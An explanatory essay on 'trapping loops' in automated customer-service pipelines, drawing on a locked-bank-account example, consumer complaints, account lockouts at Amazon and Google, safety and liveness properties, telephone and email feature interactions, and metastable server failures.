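# Loops that trap users in pipelines of individually reasonable automated components

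## What is a trapping loop?

A trapping loop is a cycle of steps in an automated service that a person can enter but cannot leave, whatever they do. It can arise even when each piece of software follows a rule that makes sense on its own. Customers who run into one on a company's help line tend to call it a "doom loop". In *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*, the consumer advocate Elliott (2026) writes of people "trapped in AI chat loops".

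Suppose a bank has locked a customer's account after several failed logins. The customer opens the help page and finds a chat assistant, which is a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to reply in ordinary language). The customer must pass an identity check before the assistant will discuss a locked account. The check is a fixed rule that sends a code to the phone number on file and unlocks the account when the customer enters the code. It sends customers who have lost that number to account settings to change it. But they can't log in to account settings while the account is locked, so the settings page sends them back to the assistant.

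A customer whose phone number on file is current gets through in a minute, but one who has changed numbers, and whose old number now belongs to a stranger, stays in the loop indefinitely.

| State | Rule | Next step with a current number | Next step with an old number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Discusses no locked account before the identity check | Identity check | Identity check |
| Identity check | Sends a code to the number on file; without that number, go to settings | Unlocked | Settings |
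| Settings | Changes the number only after a login; if the account is locked, go to the assistant | (never needed) | Assistant |
| Unlocked | The customer is back in | End | Never reached |

Each rule is meant to stop thieves. If the assistant discussed locked accounts with anybody, a thief could ask it for the balance. If the identity check sent its code to whatever number the customer typed in, a thief could type in his own. If the settings page let people change the number without logging in, a thief could change it to his own and then pass the identity check.

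Real rules look much the same. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), a test of customer-service assistants, includes a policy for an invented bank named Rho-Bank. The assistant must verify a customer before it looks up a balance or changes a phone number, and must reveal nothing about the customer until then. A full name is not enough, so the customer has to give two correct items out of date of birth, email, phone number and address. The bank in the example accepts only the phone, but at Rho-Bank a customer with an outdated number could still get through, as could a thief who knew the customer's birthday and email address.

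The digital identity guidelines of NIST, the US standards institute, contain a rule similar to the settings rule. A person who wants to add an authenticator (a password, a phone, a security key) to an account must first authenticate with what the account already has. NIST also tells providers to assume that a lost authenticator is in the wrong hands, because leaving a compromised one active usually does more harm than cancelling a good one by mistake. The guidelines do require providers to support at least one method of account recovery, such as codes the customer saved in advance or a repeat of the original identity proofing. Providers that send recovery codes to an address must let customers register at least two addresses. A customer who registered only one and lost it can still be stuck if the provider supports no other method.

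Elliott (2026), in *Is there a way out of this Amazon account recovery black hole?*, reports the case of Henry Dickson, an Amazon customer of more than twenty years whose iPad failed during an update. When Dickson reinstalled the shopping app and tried to log in, Amazon sent an approval request to the app on that iPad, where he could see it only after logging in. Amazon's recovery link for uploading a driver's license also required a login. Dickson spoke to a dozen representatives over several days, and each escalation ended in a form email with the same link. In another case Elliott took up, a customer had changed phone numbers, but Amazon's security codes were still tied to the old one. Amazon's standard advice for that problem starts in the account settings, which he couldn't reach because he was locked out.

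### Components, handoffs and exits

A *component* is one automated part with its own rule or model. The assistant, the identity check and the settings page are the three components in the example. Together they form a *pipeline*, a group of components, and sometimes people, that pass a user's case among them. In a *handoff*, one component passes a case to another, along with any accompanying information. The handoffs in the example carry almost no information. When the customer comes back from the settings page, they start a new conversation, and the assistant has no record of the earlier visit.

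An *exit* is a state in which the case is settled, or in which a person with authority to settle it has taken it on. A person who can only resend the link is another step in the loop. Dickson reached plenty of people, but as Elliott remarks, front-line agents rarely have the power to bypass two-factor authentication (a login that needs a second proof besides the password).

A final refusal with reasons settles a request and is an exit from the loop, even though the customer doesn't get what he wanted. Under the model telecom policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), another test for customer-service assistants, the assistant must deny requests that break the rules and transfer a customer to a human only when the request lies outside what the assistant can do. A customer who is refused with reasons knows the outcome and can dispute it, complain to a regulator, open a new account or let the matter drop,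 whereas a customer in the loop has no decision to dispute because nobody has made one.

A harsh refusal can still count as an exit. IDPro, a professional association for people who work on digital identity, says that Reddit users who lose their password, backup codes and second-factor devices lose their account "without recourse". IDPro considers this design defensible, depending on the threats a site faces. The case has reached an exit if Reddit tells the user plainly that the account is gone and why, but not if the help page sends the user back to the login form.

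A customer who gives up has not exited the loop, because the account is still locked and the request is still open. If giving up counted as an exit, the definition would be useless, since every loop would have an exit and customers would leave the most exasperating loops fastest. Being cut off is not an exit either, for a similar reason. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) applies the same rule in its banking task, where a conversation that stops before its proper end scores zero regardless of the state of the customer's records.

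A *trapping loop* is a cycle of steps that a user can enter but cannot leave, whatever they do. Whether a loop meets this definition depends on what the pipeline includes. Dickson got his account back after he emailed an Amazon executive and Elliott contacted the company on his behalf, but neither route was part of the recovery process that Amazon had offered him. Judged by that process alone, he was in a trapping loop. If emailing an executive counts as part of the pipeline, the loop had an exit, but one that few customers know about. The stricter reading seems better, because users who can't find a journalist to help them would remain locked out, but anyone who diagnoses a loop should state where the pipeline ends.

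### Deadlock, livelock and loops that end

Computer scientists have older names for systems that stop making progress. In a *deadlock*, every party waits for another, so none can proceed. Dickson's first problem was a deadlock because the login required an approval in the app, and the app required a login. In the locked-account example, no component waits for another. The assistant answers at once, the identity check responds within seconds, and the settings page loads.

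That is closer to a *livelock*, a state in which the parties keep acting but the case makes no progress. Edward Ashcroft coined the word in 1975 in connection with airline booking systems. The usual example is two people in a corridor who keep stepping aside in the same direction. They will probably get past each other because either can stand still for a moment, but the customer with the old number has no such move. A trapping loop is a livelock for as long as the customer keeps trying, with the further condition that nothing the customer can do will resolve the case. The same three components can serve thousands of customers with current phone numbers at the same time, and none of them will notice anything wrong.

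In a *loop with a rare exit*, users can get out, but so seldom that most give up first. Suppose each pass gives a customer a 2 percent chance of reaching someone who can reset the phone number, and 30 percent of those who fail on a given pass give up for good. If nobody gave up, everyone would eventually get out. Because some do, the share who get out is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.30), or about 6 percent.

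Exits can also be hard to notice. Under the Rho-Bank policy of Shi and colleagues, when a customer asks for a human about something the assistant can handle, the assistant first offers its own help. It may transfer the customer only after the fourth request. If the bank in the example had that rule, and its human staff could change the number on file, the loop would no longer be a trapping loop, but a customer who hung up after three requests would not discover the exit.

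Some loops are useful. A programmer may run a test, correct the code and rerun the test thirty times. This loop is healthy because each pass changes the code and a passing test ends it. The identity check contains a similar small loop for customers who mistype their verification code and request another.

### What "individually reasonable" means

A component is individually reasonable if it meets its own specification (the statement of what it should do) and if a reviewer who saw only that component would approve it. The second condition rules out components that meet a bad specification, such as a settings page designed to erase a customer's address every week.

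Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used such a reviewer to score customer-service agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They gave a language model the record of one agent's conversation and actions, and a list of constraints. The model had to flag an agent that opened an account given only a name, skipped a required security question, or made an unauthorized exception after an emotional appeal or a threat to complain. Rabanser and colleagues also told the model to treat an agent's refusal to cancel as correct when policy forbade the cancellation.

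A judge with these instructions would have no reason to flag the locked-account assistant's behavior, whether on the customer's first visit or the tenth. It would flag an error if the assistant broke the loop by letting the customer through without the code. Rabanser and colleagues also ran a second judge that listed errors of every kind, including failure to complete the requested task. That judge might well flag that the customer was still locked out, even though none of the assistant's permitted actions would have helped.

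### Safety, liveness and alignment

All three rules in the example forbid something: no discussion before the check, no unlocking without the code, no new number without a login. None of them requires that the customer's problem ever be solved. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) distinguished these two types of requirement for programs that run several processes at once, and argued that a proof of correctness has to cover both. A *safety property* states that something will not happen, and a *liveness property* states that something must happen. Lamport later described them as what a program is allowed to do and what it must eventually do. "Safety" in this sense is much narrower than in "AI safety".

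*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made the distinction exact. It treats a run of a program as an endless sequence of states (a run that stops repeats its last state forever) and a property as a set of acceptable runs.

- A property is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at some identifiable point, after which no continuation can repair the damage.
- A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run, however unpromising, has some continuation that satisfies the property.

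They also proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property, so a specification that contains only prohibitions may be missing the liveness part. One of their examples of liveness is guaranteed service, the requirement that every request for service eventually succeeds. The requirement that every case entering the pipeline reaches an exit has the same form.

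When the customer with the old number is on the three-hundredth lap, every safety property still holds. The assistant has disclosed nothing, no code has gone to a stranger who typed in a new number, and the settings page has changed nothing. These properties would also hold if the bank switched all three components off. The liveness property has failed, but not on any particular lap, because three hundred unsuccessful laps do not by themselves rule out success on the next. We can only know that the customer will never succeed by examining the rules and finding that no path leads out of the loop.

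Hillel Wayne, who writes about software verification, points out that specifications have implicit timescales. A message about brunch that arrives ten days late might as well not have arrived. A loop with a rare exit can therefore formally satisfy a liveness property and still fail nearly everyone in it. Adding a deadline fixes the requirement and turns it into a safety property. "Every case reaches an exit within five working days" is a safety property because there is a definite moment at which the pipeline breaks it. "No case ever enters a state from which it cannot reach an exit" is a safety property for the same reason, and Alpern and Schneider classify freedom from deadlock as one on the same grounds.

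The remaining term, *alignment*, comes from AI research. Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* calls an AI aligned with its operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano compares such an AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible but may still make mistakes. Of the three components in the example, only the assistant could be trying to do anything, because the other two are fixed rules. To cover both kinds, we can call a component aligned when it acts as the people concerned intend. Here those people are the bank and its customers. The bank intends to keep thieves out, and each component acts accordingly. The bank presumably also intends account owners to get back into their accounts, as the owners certainly do, but none of the three specifications includes that intention.

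## Who gets caught in such loops, and are they accidents?

*Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023) is the best-known official account of these loops. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that oversees banks and lenders on their customers' behalf, based it on complaints from the public, company press releases, trade articles and surveys by others. It ran no experiment or survey of its own. By then, all ten of the largest US commercial banks had a chatbot, and more than 98 million people had used one in 2022. Much of the industry relied on simple programs that matched keywords or followed a decision tree, and banks had only begun to try language models, so the study mostly describes an older generation of software.

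The study uses "doom loops" for automated replies that take a customer through "continuous loops of repetitive, unhelpful jargon or legalese" without a way to reach a human. According to the CFPB, this usually happens when the chatbot can't handle the customer's problem. A doom loop in this sense is not quite a trapping loop, because one bad chatbot can cause it and the customer might still get help at a branch or by post. In an interview for Marketplace's *For banking customers, AI chatbots may have trust issues* (2023), Erie Meyer, then the agency's chief technologist, used the term more broadly to include people who are sent on to another person or department.

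### What the complaints describe

One complaint in the CFPB study closely resembles the locked-account example. In June 2020, someone received a debt collection notice from a company where they had no account. The company's phone line kept asking for account information. Its online chat went through the same questions several times and then told them to log in. The person wrote, "I don't have an account, how can I login?"

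A company shouldn't tell strangers who owes what, so it is reasonable for it to ask for an account number before it discusses a debt. The login page has the same purpose. But these checks only work for people who have an account, and people who have received a bill by mistake often don't. US law lets people dispute a debt collector's claim by letter, so a letter may well have been a way out of the loop. Nothing in the complaint suggests that the phone line or the chat mentioned this option.

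Another customer disputed a transaction through a bank's chat service. The first agent promised to open a dispute and give a provisional credit within 48 hours. When neither happened, a second agent confirmed that the first had never opened the dispute and promised to open it, but could not supply a case number. Forty-eight hours later, the customer was explaining everything to a third agent. The CFPB describes this case in its discussion of chatbots, but the customer mentioned only a "chat agent", which could have been a person. Either way, each promise began a new wait, and the customer had no case number to cite in the next conversation.

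In a complaint from October 2022, a customer reported that a mortgage company could not obtain their credit report because it was apparently frozen. The customer's online account and the automated phone line both indicated that the report was unfrozen. For two weeks, the customer and the mortgage company tried to reach an employee who could find out why the company still couldn't obtain it, and the refinancing was on hold.

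One complaint in the study does not fit the pattern because it describes a plain software bug. In April 2022 a customer reported that a bank's mobile chatbot kept asking which account the question was about. Any tester who opened the app on the same kind of phone could have found the bug, and no reviewer who looked at the chatbot on its own would have approved it. The people in the other complaints had ordinary requests but unusual circumstances, such as a debt notice without an account or a freeze that no screen displayed.

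The CFPB says people with limited English are also at risk, because a rule-based chatbot may recognize a dispute only if the customer uses particular words. It also points out that customers can't see any of this when they choose a bank. They learn how a bank handles an unusual problem only once they have one, which makes it hard for a bank to attract them with better service.

### How common are they?

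The banking industry replied that most customers are satisfied. That may be true, and it is compatible with everything in the complaints, because an average over all customers barely reflects a problem that affects very few of them. If one in a thousand of the 98 million people who used a bank chatbot in 2022 had ended up in a loop, 98,000 people would have been caught, and 99.9 percent of users could still have told a satisfaction survey that they had no such trouble.

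The CFPB study cites contrary survey figures from a *Forbes* article, according to which 80 percent of people who dealt with a chatbot came away more frustrated and 78 percent then needed a human. The study does not describe who answered or how they were chosen. The 78 percent figure also doesn't show how many people were unable to reach a human.

Complaint counts can't settle the question. Berry (2026), in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*, reported that the agency received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024. The agency blamed abuse of the portal by credit repair firms and social media influencers. Bank service can't have become twice as bad in a year, so the count doesn't measure how often things go wrong. The agency's annual report, CFPB (2026), reduces the inflation by leaving out duplicates and complaints that the agency found it could not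 act on. But it still misses customers who gave up without complaining, and loops probably produce many of them.

Newer surveys mostly measure attitudes. In September and October 2025, Consumer Reports (2026) asked 4,073 US adults about AI in financial services. Thirty-eight percent thought the risks outweighed the benefits, 23 percent thought the opposite, and 39 percent were unsure. Consumer Reports' *AI in Consumer Finance Landscape Analysis* (2026) reports that 75 percent of respondents to the same survey were at least somewhat concerned about bias or unfair treatment, and only 8 percent believed that current law protected them adequately. People can hold these opinions without ever having been stuck in a loop, and those who have been stuck may blame the bank rather than the AI.

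Governments have acted without waiting for data on how often people get caught in these loops. In October 2026, New York City proposed a rule that would protect consumers from what *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot 'doom loops' in New York* (Gold, 2026) calls a "doom loop". The city cited new research by the advocacy group Protect Borrowers and Columbia Law School's Center for Law and the Economy, according to *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (Protect Borrowers, 2026). A California rule due on January 1, 2027 gives businesses 15 minutes to try to connect a customer with a person, or else they must call the customer back, according to *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (PYMNTS, 2026).

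Counting loops properly requires records that follow each case from one handoff to the next. Companies have such records but seldom publish them. Volvo IT, the computing arm of the vehicle maker Volvo Group, published an incident log for the BPI Challenge 2013, a contest in process mining, which uses time-stamped logs to reconstruct how work actually flows. The log covers 7,554 cases and 65,533 events, and identifies the support team behind each event. Volvo IT asked contestants, among other things, which teams and products were most involved in "ping-pong", its word for support teams sending cases back and forth.

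Those teams consisted largely of people, so cases were bouncing between departments well before language models arrived. Counting loops in the log takes care, because a case that returns to a team it has already visited is not necessarily in a loop. The second team may have found the missing detail and sent the case back to the right place. An analyst would have to know whether anything had changed between the two visits, and a list of team names and times doesn't always show that.

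Customers see even less. The person with the debt notice knew that the chat had sent them to the login page, but didn't know whether the chat and the phone line ran on the same software, or whether any employee had a queue for people without accounts. A loop with a rare exit looks the same as a trapping loop to nearly everyone in it.

### A father without a Google account

*A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (Kashmir Hill, *New York Times*, 2022) describes one of the best-documented lockouts, which involves several companies. In February 2021, Mark, a father in San Francisco, had a son with a painful swelling in the groin, and a nurse asked for photographs before a video consultation. Mark took them with his phone, which backed them up to Google. An automated scan flagged them as possible child sexual abuse material, and Google disabled his account two days after he took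 them.

Mark lost his email, contacts, years of family photographs and, because Google was also his mobile carrier, his phone number. Other websites sent security codes to that phone number or email address, so he couldn't log in to those either. He asked Google for a review and explained about the infection. A few days later Google refused, without further explanation.

The San Francisco police investigated and concluded that no crime had occurred. The investigator had tried to reach Mark, but his phone number and email address no longer worked. When Mark asked him to tell Google that he was innocent, the investigator said Mark would have to talk to Google himself. Mark appealed again with the police report, but Google still did not restore the account.

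Strictly speaking, Mark was not in a trapping loop at Google, because Google considered his appeal and rejected it, although a rejection without reasons is a poor way out. He was much closer to one at the other websites, where he had to prove his identity with a phone number and an email address he could no longer use. Sending a code to a phone is a common safeguard, and those websites had no reason to plan for a customer who loses his phone number, email and backups on the same afternoon. No company was in a position to test the whole pipeline, because none of them ran all of it.

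The BBC's 2025 reports on Meta describe similar trouble on a larger social media platform. Meta had banned Instagram users after wrongly accusing them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation, and it restored several accounts after the BBC asked its press office about them. Like Henry Dickson, the Amazon customer who emailed an executive and enlisted a columnist, these users got out by a route outside the appeal process.

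Nobody seems to have profited from Mark's troubles. Google lost a paying phone customer, and the other websites lost a user. Companies have good reasons to scan for abuse images and to be slow to reverse a ban, and those reasons are enough to explain what happened to him.

### The case that loops pay

Many officials think that bad customer service is deliberate. Samuel Levine, New York City's commissioner for consumer protection, said that companies have hidden behind technology to "ignore customer complaints" and "stymie refunds" (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). The federal "Time is Money" initiative of 2024 likewise targeted processes that companies make cumbersome on purpose, including doom loops, according to Forrester's *US Government Tackles “Doom Loops” (But Risks Customer Service Chaos)*.

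The CFPB was more careful in its study, writing that replacing people with software "may also be an intentional choice" by companies that want to increase revenue or write off less, and that software may be less likely to waive a fee. For this it cites an article about rent-setting software for landlords, which is quite different from a bank's help page. The study's figure for chatbot savings, about $0.70 per interaction or $8 billion a year, comes from a market research firm's 2017 forecast.

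Economic theory offers a better argument. *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (Dukes and Zhu, 2019) models a company whose first-level agents are allowed to pay out only a limited amount. A customer who wants more has to go on to a manager, which takes time and patience. Some decide the rest of the money isn't worth the hassle, and the company keeps it.

Suppose a company owes 100 customers $60 each. The first agent can offer $20, and a manager can pay the remaining $40. If every customer went on to a manager, the company would pay $6,000. If half of them take the $20 and give up, it pays 50 × $60 + 50 × $20, or $4,000. The company saves $2,000, less the wages of a few managers, even though no agent has lied or broken a rule. A chatbot that can't issue refunds has the same role as the first agent, but with a limit of $0.

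Under the model, a company makes refunds hard to get but not impossible. Blocking them completely would reduce refund payments further, but the most determined customers would then reverse the charge through their card company, sue, or complain to a regulator, which would cost the company more than refunding them. The profit motive is therefore a good explanation for a loop that few customers escape, but a weaker one for a loop that nobody can leave.

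It also depends on what the customer wants. A company keeps the money when someone gives up on a refund or a cancellation, but when someone gives up on a locked bank account, the bank saves a few minutes of staff time and may lose a customer. Some cases fall in between. In July 2022 a credit card customer complained to the CFPB that a virtual assistant "kept sending me in circles" on the day a payment was due. The card company stood to collect a late fee, but it also wanted the payment, and a designer trying to exploit customers would be unlikely to start by making it hard for them to pay.

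The evidence of intent is strongest for cancellation processes. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon, alleging that it had enrolled people in Prime, its subscription service, without their consent and had made it hard to leave. People could join in one or two clicks, but to cancel online they had to get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Amazon employees called this process "Iliad", after Homer's long epic. The FTC also alleged that executives had slowed or rejected simpler versions because those would have hurt revenue. Amazon simplified the process shortly before the suit, and in September 2025 it settled for $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing.

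A member who kept choosing the right button in Amazon's Iliad process would eventually cancel Prime, so it wasn't a trapping loop. The case is still useful because the FTC had Amazon's internal documents, which included the process's name, and could use them to argue about intent.

Difficult subscription cancellations and misleading prices together cost New York City residents up to $162.5 million a year, according to Deputy Mayor Julie Su in the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Announces Landmark “Click-to-Cancel” Consumer Protection Rules to Ban Subscription Traps* (2026). Companies therefore have a motive to make cancelling difficult, but the figure doesn't measure how many do so deliberately.

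### Profit without a plan

A company can also benefit from a loop that nobody planned. Many companies judge a chatbot by its *containment rate*, the share of customer contacts that end without reaching a human employee. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* that this measure counts a customer who gives up and closes the chat as a success. Brinsa, a consultant who blogs about chatbot failures, gives no data on how widely companies use the measure as a target, but the flaw follows from the definition.

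Suppose a bank tests two versions of its help page on randomly chosen customers and keeps whichever has the higher containment rate. One version gives locked-out customers a phone number, and the other sends them back to the assistant. Customers who get the number call, which lowers the rate, while the others go around the loop a few times and leave. The bank keeps the second version, and the team that ran the test sees only that it "performs better". After a few years of such tests, a bank could have many loops that earn or save it money, even though no employee wanted to create them.

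So the profit doesn't show that anyone planned such a loop. But the loop isn't an innocent accident either, because the bank chose a target that rewards it. It is more useful to ask what people in the company knew, and when.

| Kind of loop | What the company's records would contain | What outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Designed | Plans or test results that count on customers giving up | Joining takes one step and leaving takes many |
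| Noticed and left alone | Reports of the loop, followed by a decision to postpone or refuse a fix | The same complaint year after year, with no change |
| Unknown | No mention of the loop until somebody outside reports it | It affects few people, costs the company money too, and disappears soon after the report |

The right-hand column is much weaker evidence than the middle one. A process for leaving may have many steps because a lawyer insisted on several warnings. A complaint may recur for years because each one went to a contractor who had no way to pass it on. A company may fix a profitable loop overnight once a journalist calls. Dates are the most useful evidence. If staff reported the loop in March, a manager saw an estimate of the cost of a fix in April, and the page was still the same in December, the company knew about the loop and left it in place, whatever its original purpose.

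The CFPB applied a similar standard when it announced its 2023 study. It told banks not to use a chatbot as their main customer service channel when it is "reasonably clear" that the chatbot can't meet customers' needs. By that standard, a bank has no excuse once the evidence is in its own files, even if no executive has read them.

It can be hard to say whether a large company has noticed a problem. Dickson told a dozen Amazon representatives about the loop he was in. If none of them had a way to report a faulty process, as opposed to a customer with a problem, the team that could have fixed the loop may not have known about it.

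## How do reasonable parts combine into a loop?

Whoever wrote the identity check in the locked-account example assumed that customers could change their phone number in settings. Nearly all of them can, so nobody wrote the assumption down. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) describes the same pattern in many kinds of software. Engineers split a system into components, design and test each one separately, and then see unexpected behavior when they combine them, usually because they made a wrong assumption about a component's surroundings. At least five kinds of wrong assumption can produce a loop, and one loop may involve several.

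### Circular prerequisites

Each component in the locked-account example requires something that the customer has to get from another component. These requirements keep thieves out, and they are fair to legitimate customers as long as they can use what they still have to get what they lack.

That assumption fails only when two things go wrong together. Customers can unlock an account if the number on file is current, and they can change an old number if the account is open. Suppose 1 in 50 customers has an old number on file and 1 in 200 gets locked out in a given month. If the two problems are unrelated, 1 in 10,000 customers will have both, or a thousand people a month at a bank with ten million customers. The real figure is probably higher, because people who get a new phone often have to log in again and may have forgotten the password. A tester who tries the two problems separately will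 find that both can be fixed.

### Mutual forwarding

Zave's *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (AT&T, 1999) describes an office worker, Alice, who signs up for a mobility service. Her office phone forwards every call to the service, which forwards it to the location listed in her personal data. This works while Alice is at home or traveling. When the listed location is her office, the service sends the call to her office phone, which sends it back to the service.

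The office phone has to forward every call to the service so that the service can find Alice when she is out. The service has to try the office because she is there the rest of the time. Each rule works only if whatever receives the call doesn't forward it again.

Cisco, which makes telephone equipment, calls this a forwarding loop because it comes from the diversion settings on people's phones. It distinguishes this from a simple routing loop, in which each exchange that can't find the person passes the call to the next until the call comes back. Company departments can also send customers around in a loop, even though "Not ours, try billing" is a reasonable answer if billing knows more.

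Small businesses build such loops by accident. The business phone provider 8x8 says in its help page *What are call loops and how can I avoid them* that the most common example is a recorded menu that sends callers to a group of phones, which send unanswered calls back to the menu. The loop ends when somebody picks up, so the office may not notice it until a day when nobody answers. Further callers then often get a busy signal.

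In *When Automation Becomes Bureaucracy*, a blogger describes trying to change a Delta flight from London to Seattle. The website couldn't change the ticket because Virgin was involved in the flight, and the phone menu kept sending the caller back to the website. Most callers may well be able to use the website, but this one had already tried. The change took nearly two hours and several calls.

Automatic email replies can keep triggering each other without a person taking part. In *Problems with automatic ("answering machine") mail responders*, Heddaya (1985) imagined A writing to B, who is out of town, and then leaving town as well. B's machine replies that B is away, A's machine replies that A is away, and the exchange continues until one of them returns.

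Evermann (2001), in *mail loops*, later reported a real case in which someone sent a request to a mailing-list program and went on holiday. The person's email program answered the list's reply with two vacation messages. The list program couldn't interpret them and sent back an error message for each, which drew four more vacation messages. If the number kept doubling, the tenth round would contain 1,024 vacation messages. Williams (2001), in *loops with "out of office/vacation" autoresponders*, reported that a similar loop that year sent 5,000 messages to the members of a new mailing list before anyone caught it.

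A vacation message is a courtesy, and an error message helps people who mistype a command. Both make sense if a person reads them, but if each message goes to the program that sends the other, the two programs can keep replying to each other. Two language-model agents that each answer every message could get stuck in the same kind of loop.

### Feature interaction

Telephone engineers call the wider problem *feature interaction*, which occurs when one feature changes how another behaves. A *feature* is an addition to a basic service, such as call waiting or call forwarding. According to *Feature interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2002), different developers usually add features at different times and develop and test them in isolation.

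Suppose someone has both call waiting and a feature that forwards calls when the line is busy. If a second call arrives during a conversation, call waiting should announce it and the other feature should forward it, but the phone can't do both. This interaction isn't a loop, because only one feature takes effect, and most interactions are of this kind. Zave also points out that some interactions are useful. A doctor who calls patients from home under an office number will still get their return calls if the office number has a feature that finds the doctor.

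Interactions are common even among a handful of features. *Making a Simple Interface Complex* (Griffeth, 1996) examined eight familiar telephone features, including call waiting, three-way calling and 911. Of their 28 possible pairs, 20 interacted, in 37 different ways. A set of n features has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a hundred features would have 4,950. Calder and colleagues concluded that there were too many possible scenarios for manual inspection or simple testing.

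Email features interact in a similar way. *Generalising Feature Interactions in Email* (Calder and Miller, 2003) models five of them: encryption, decryption, filtering, forwarding and automatic replies. Calder and Miller used a model checker, a program that searches every state a model can reach. Each feature met its own requirement when switched on alone, but with two switched on at a time they found eight interactions, including one between two users who forward their mail to each other. They based their model on one that R. J. Hall presented in 2000. Hall listed 27 interactions among ten common email features and concluded that nine of the ten needed revision to work together.

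Calder and Miller looked only at pairs because, in earlier studies, interactions among three features had almost always shown up between two of them. The locked-account loop would be an exception, because if a helpful bank clerk replaced any one of its three components, the other two would work well together.

### Handoffs that lose the history

In Calder and Miller's model, the software automatically replies only to the first message from each correspondent. This rule is enough to end Heddaya's exchange after one reply from each side. But the software has to keep a record of whom it has answered, and many customer service handoffs don't preserve such a record.

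At the fictional Rho-Bank, the assistant may transfer a customer to a human only after the fourth request. Suppose the bank in the locked-account example adopts this rule, and its assistant restarts the count in every conversation. A customer asks for a human three times, then agrees to try the identity check the assistant suggests. The check leads to settings, and settings leads to a new conversation, where the count is zero again. A customer who cooperates this way every time never reaches a human, even though asking a fourth time in the first conversation would have worked.

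Starting afresh is sensible because the assistant can't safely attach the record of an earlier conversation before the identity check, as somebody else might be using the same computer. The counter is sensible too, since many people who ask for a human have a question the assistant could answer. But it measures persistence correctly only if the whole case takes place in one conversation.

Limits on call forwarding in telephone switches have had the same problem. Under the *NEAX2400 IPX Feature Programming Manual*, a guide to an office telephone exchange, a call can be forwarded at most five times in a row by phones set to forward all calls or to forward when busy. The count restarts when a phone forwards the call because nobody answers. A call that reaches unanswered phones often enough can therefore be forwarded many more than five times without breaking the limit.

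### Corrections that undo each other

Suppose a help desk closes any ticket that has seen no activity for five days. This is a good way to clear out old tickets, because customers rarely write in to say a problem is solved. Another rule reopens a ticket when the customer replies that the problem is still there, and puts it at the back of the queue so that nobody can get ahead by reviving an old request.

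Now the wait in the queue grows to eight days. A ticket closes on day five, before any employee has read it. The customer replies at once, the ticket goes to the back of the queue, and it closes again on day ten. As long as the wait stays at eight days, the ticket will keep closing before an employee reaches it.

The closing rule treats silence as a sign that the customer is satisfied, but here the silence comes from the help desk. The reopening rule assumes that an employee has already tried once to solve the problem. Everything worked when the queue was four days long, and neither rule has changed since. The loop may disappear after a quiet month, before anyone investigates. Until then, the manager's report will show that no ticket stays open for more than five days.

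*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case on a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A program called a cluster manager had to keep a minimum number of servers running. Each running server sent it a regular signal, called a heartbeat. When a server's heartbeat failed to arrive, the manager put that server to sleep and woke a spare.

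After several servers crashed, the others had to take on their work, and some became too busy to send heartbeats. The manager put those servers to sleep and woke replacements, but waking a server took longer than putting one to sleep, which was immediate. In the meantime, the remaining servers had even more work and missed their heartbeats too. When the replacements woke, they were also overloaded because the old servers were asleep. The number of running servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed machines had recovered.

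The manager's rule is correct if silent servers are dead. Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed a manager that also works when silent servers are still alive. It waits long enough for replacements to arrive before it puts a silent server to sleep. If waking a server takes 60 seconds and the manager checks for heartbeats every 10 seconds, it waits more than 70 seconds. They proved that, in a simplified model of the platform, this manager always restores and maintains the required number of servers.

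In another reported incident, a failed air conditioner let a server overheat. A temperature controller put the server to sleep to cool it down, but a load balancer, which distributes work among servers, treated the sleeping server as idle and sent it more work, which kept it hot. Internet routing policies can also override one another's choices indefinitely.

### Retries that add load

Retrying after a failure usually makes sense because most failures are brief, but not when the retry itself helps cause the failure. Zave gives the example of a telephone feature called Call ASAP, which waits until two people's phones are both free, rings its subscriber, and then rings the other person. If either call fails, it tries again shortly afterwards. Alice and Bob each use it to call the other. When both phones become free, each copy of the feature rings its own subscriber and then finds the other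 phone busy. Both copies wait the same short time and fail again, although both phones are idle between attempts.

When thousands of people use a service, retries can overwhelm it. Farahbakhsh and colleagues simulated a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and receives 30 new ones, which leaves room for five more. Any unanswered request is sent again every four steps, so 20 waiting requests generate 20 / 4 = 5 retries per step and use up the spare capacity. If a surge leaves many more than that waiting, requests and retries arrive faster than the server can handle them. The server also wastes time on retries of requests it has already answered. In the simulation, the server recovered from a small surge, but after a larger one the backlog kept growing even though new requests had gone back to 30 per step.

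*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced a general framework for such cases. In a *metastable failure*, a system stays broken after the trigger has gone because its own reaction keeps it broken. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) explains that in an ordinary overload, throughput recovers once the shock has passed.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of companies taking this risk for good reasons. A database can handle 300 requests per second. Its operator adds a cache, a fast store of recent answers, which answers 90 percent of requests, so the service can handle 3,000 per second. If the cache fails at full load, all 3,000 requests per second go to the database. The paper calls running above 300 requests per second a vulnerable state. Operators choose it because staying below 300, where a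 cache failure would do no harm, would waste most of the capacity they paid for.

Huang and colleagues went through hundreds of public incident reports to find out whether metastable failures really happen. They studied 22 such failures at 11 organizations, including one case from inside Twitter. At least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in the preceding decade were metastable. Retries kept more than half of the 22 failures going. Outages most commonly lasted four to ten hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days.

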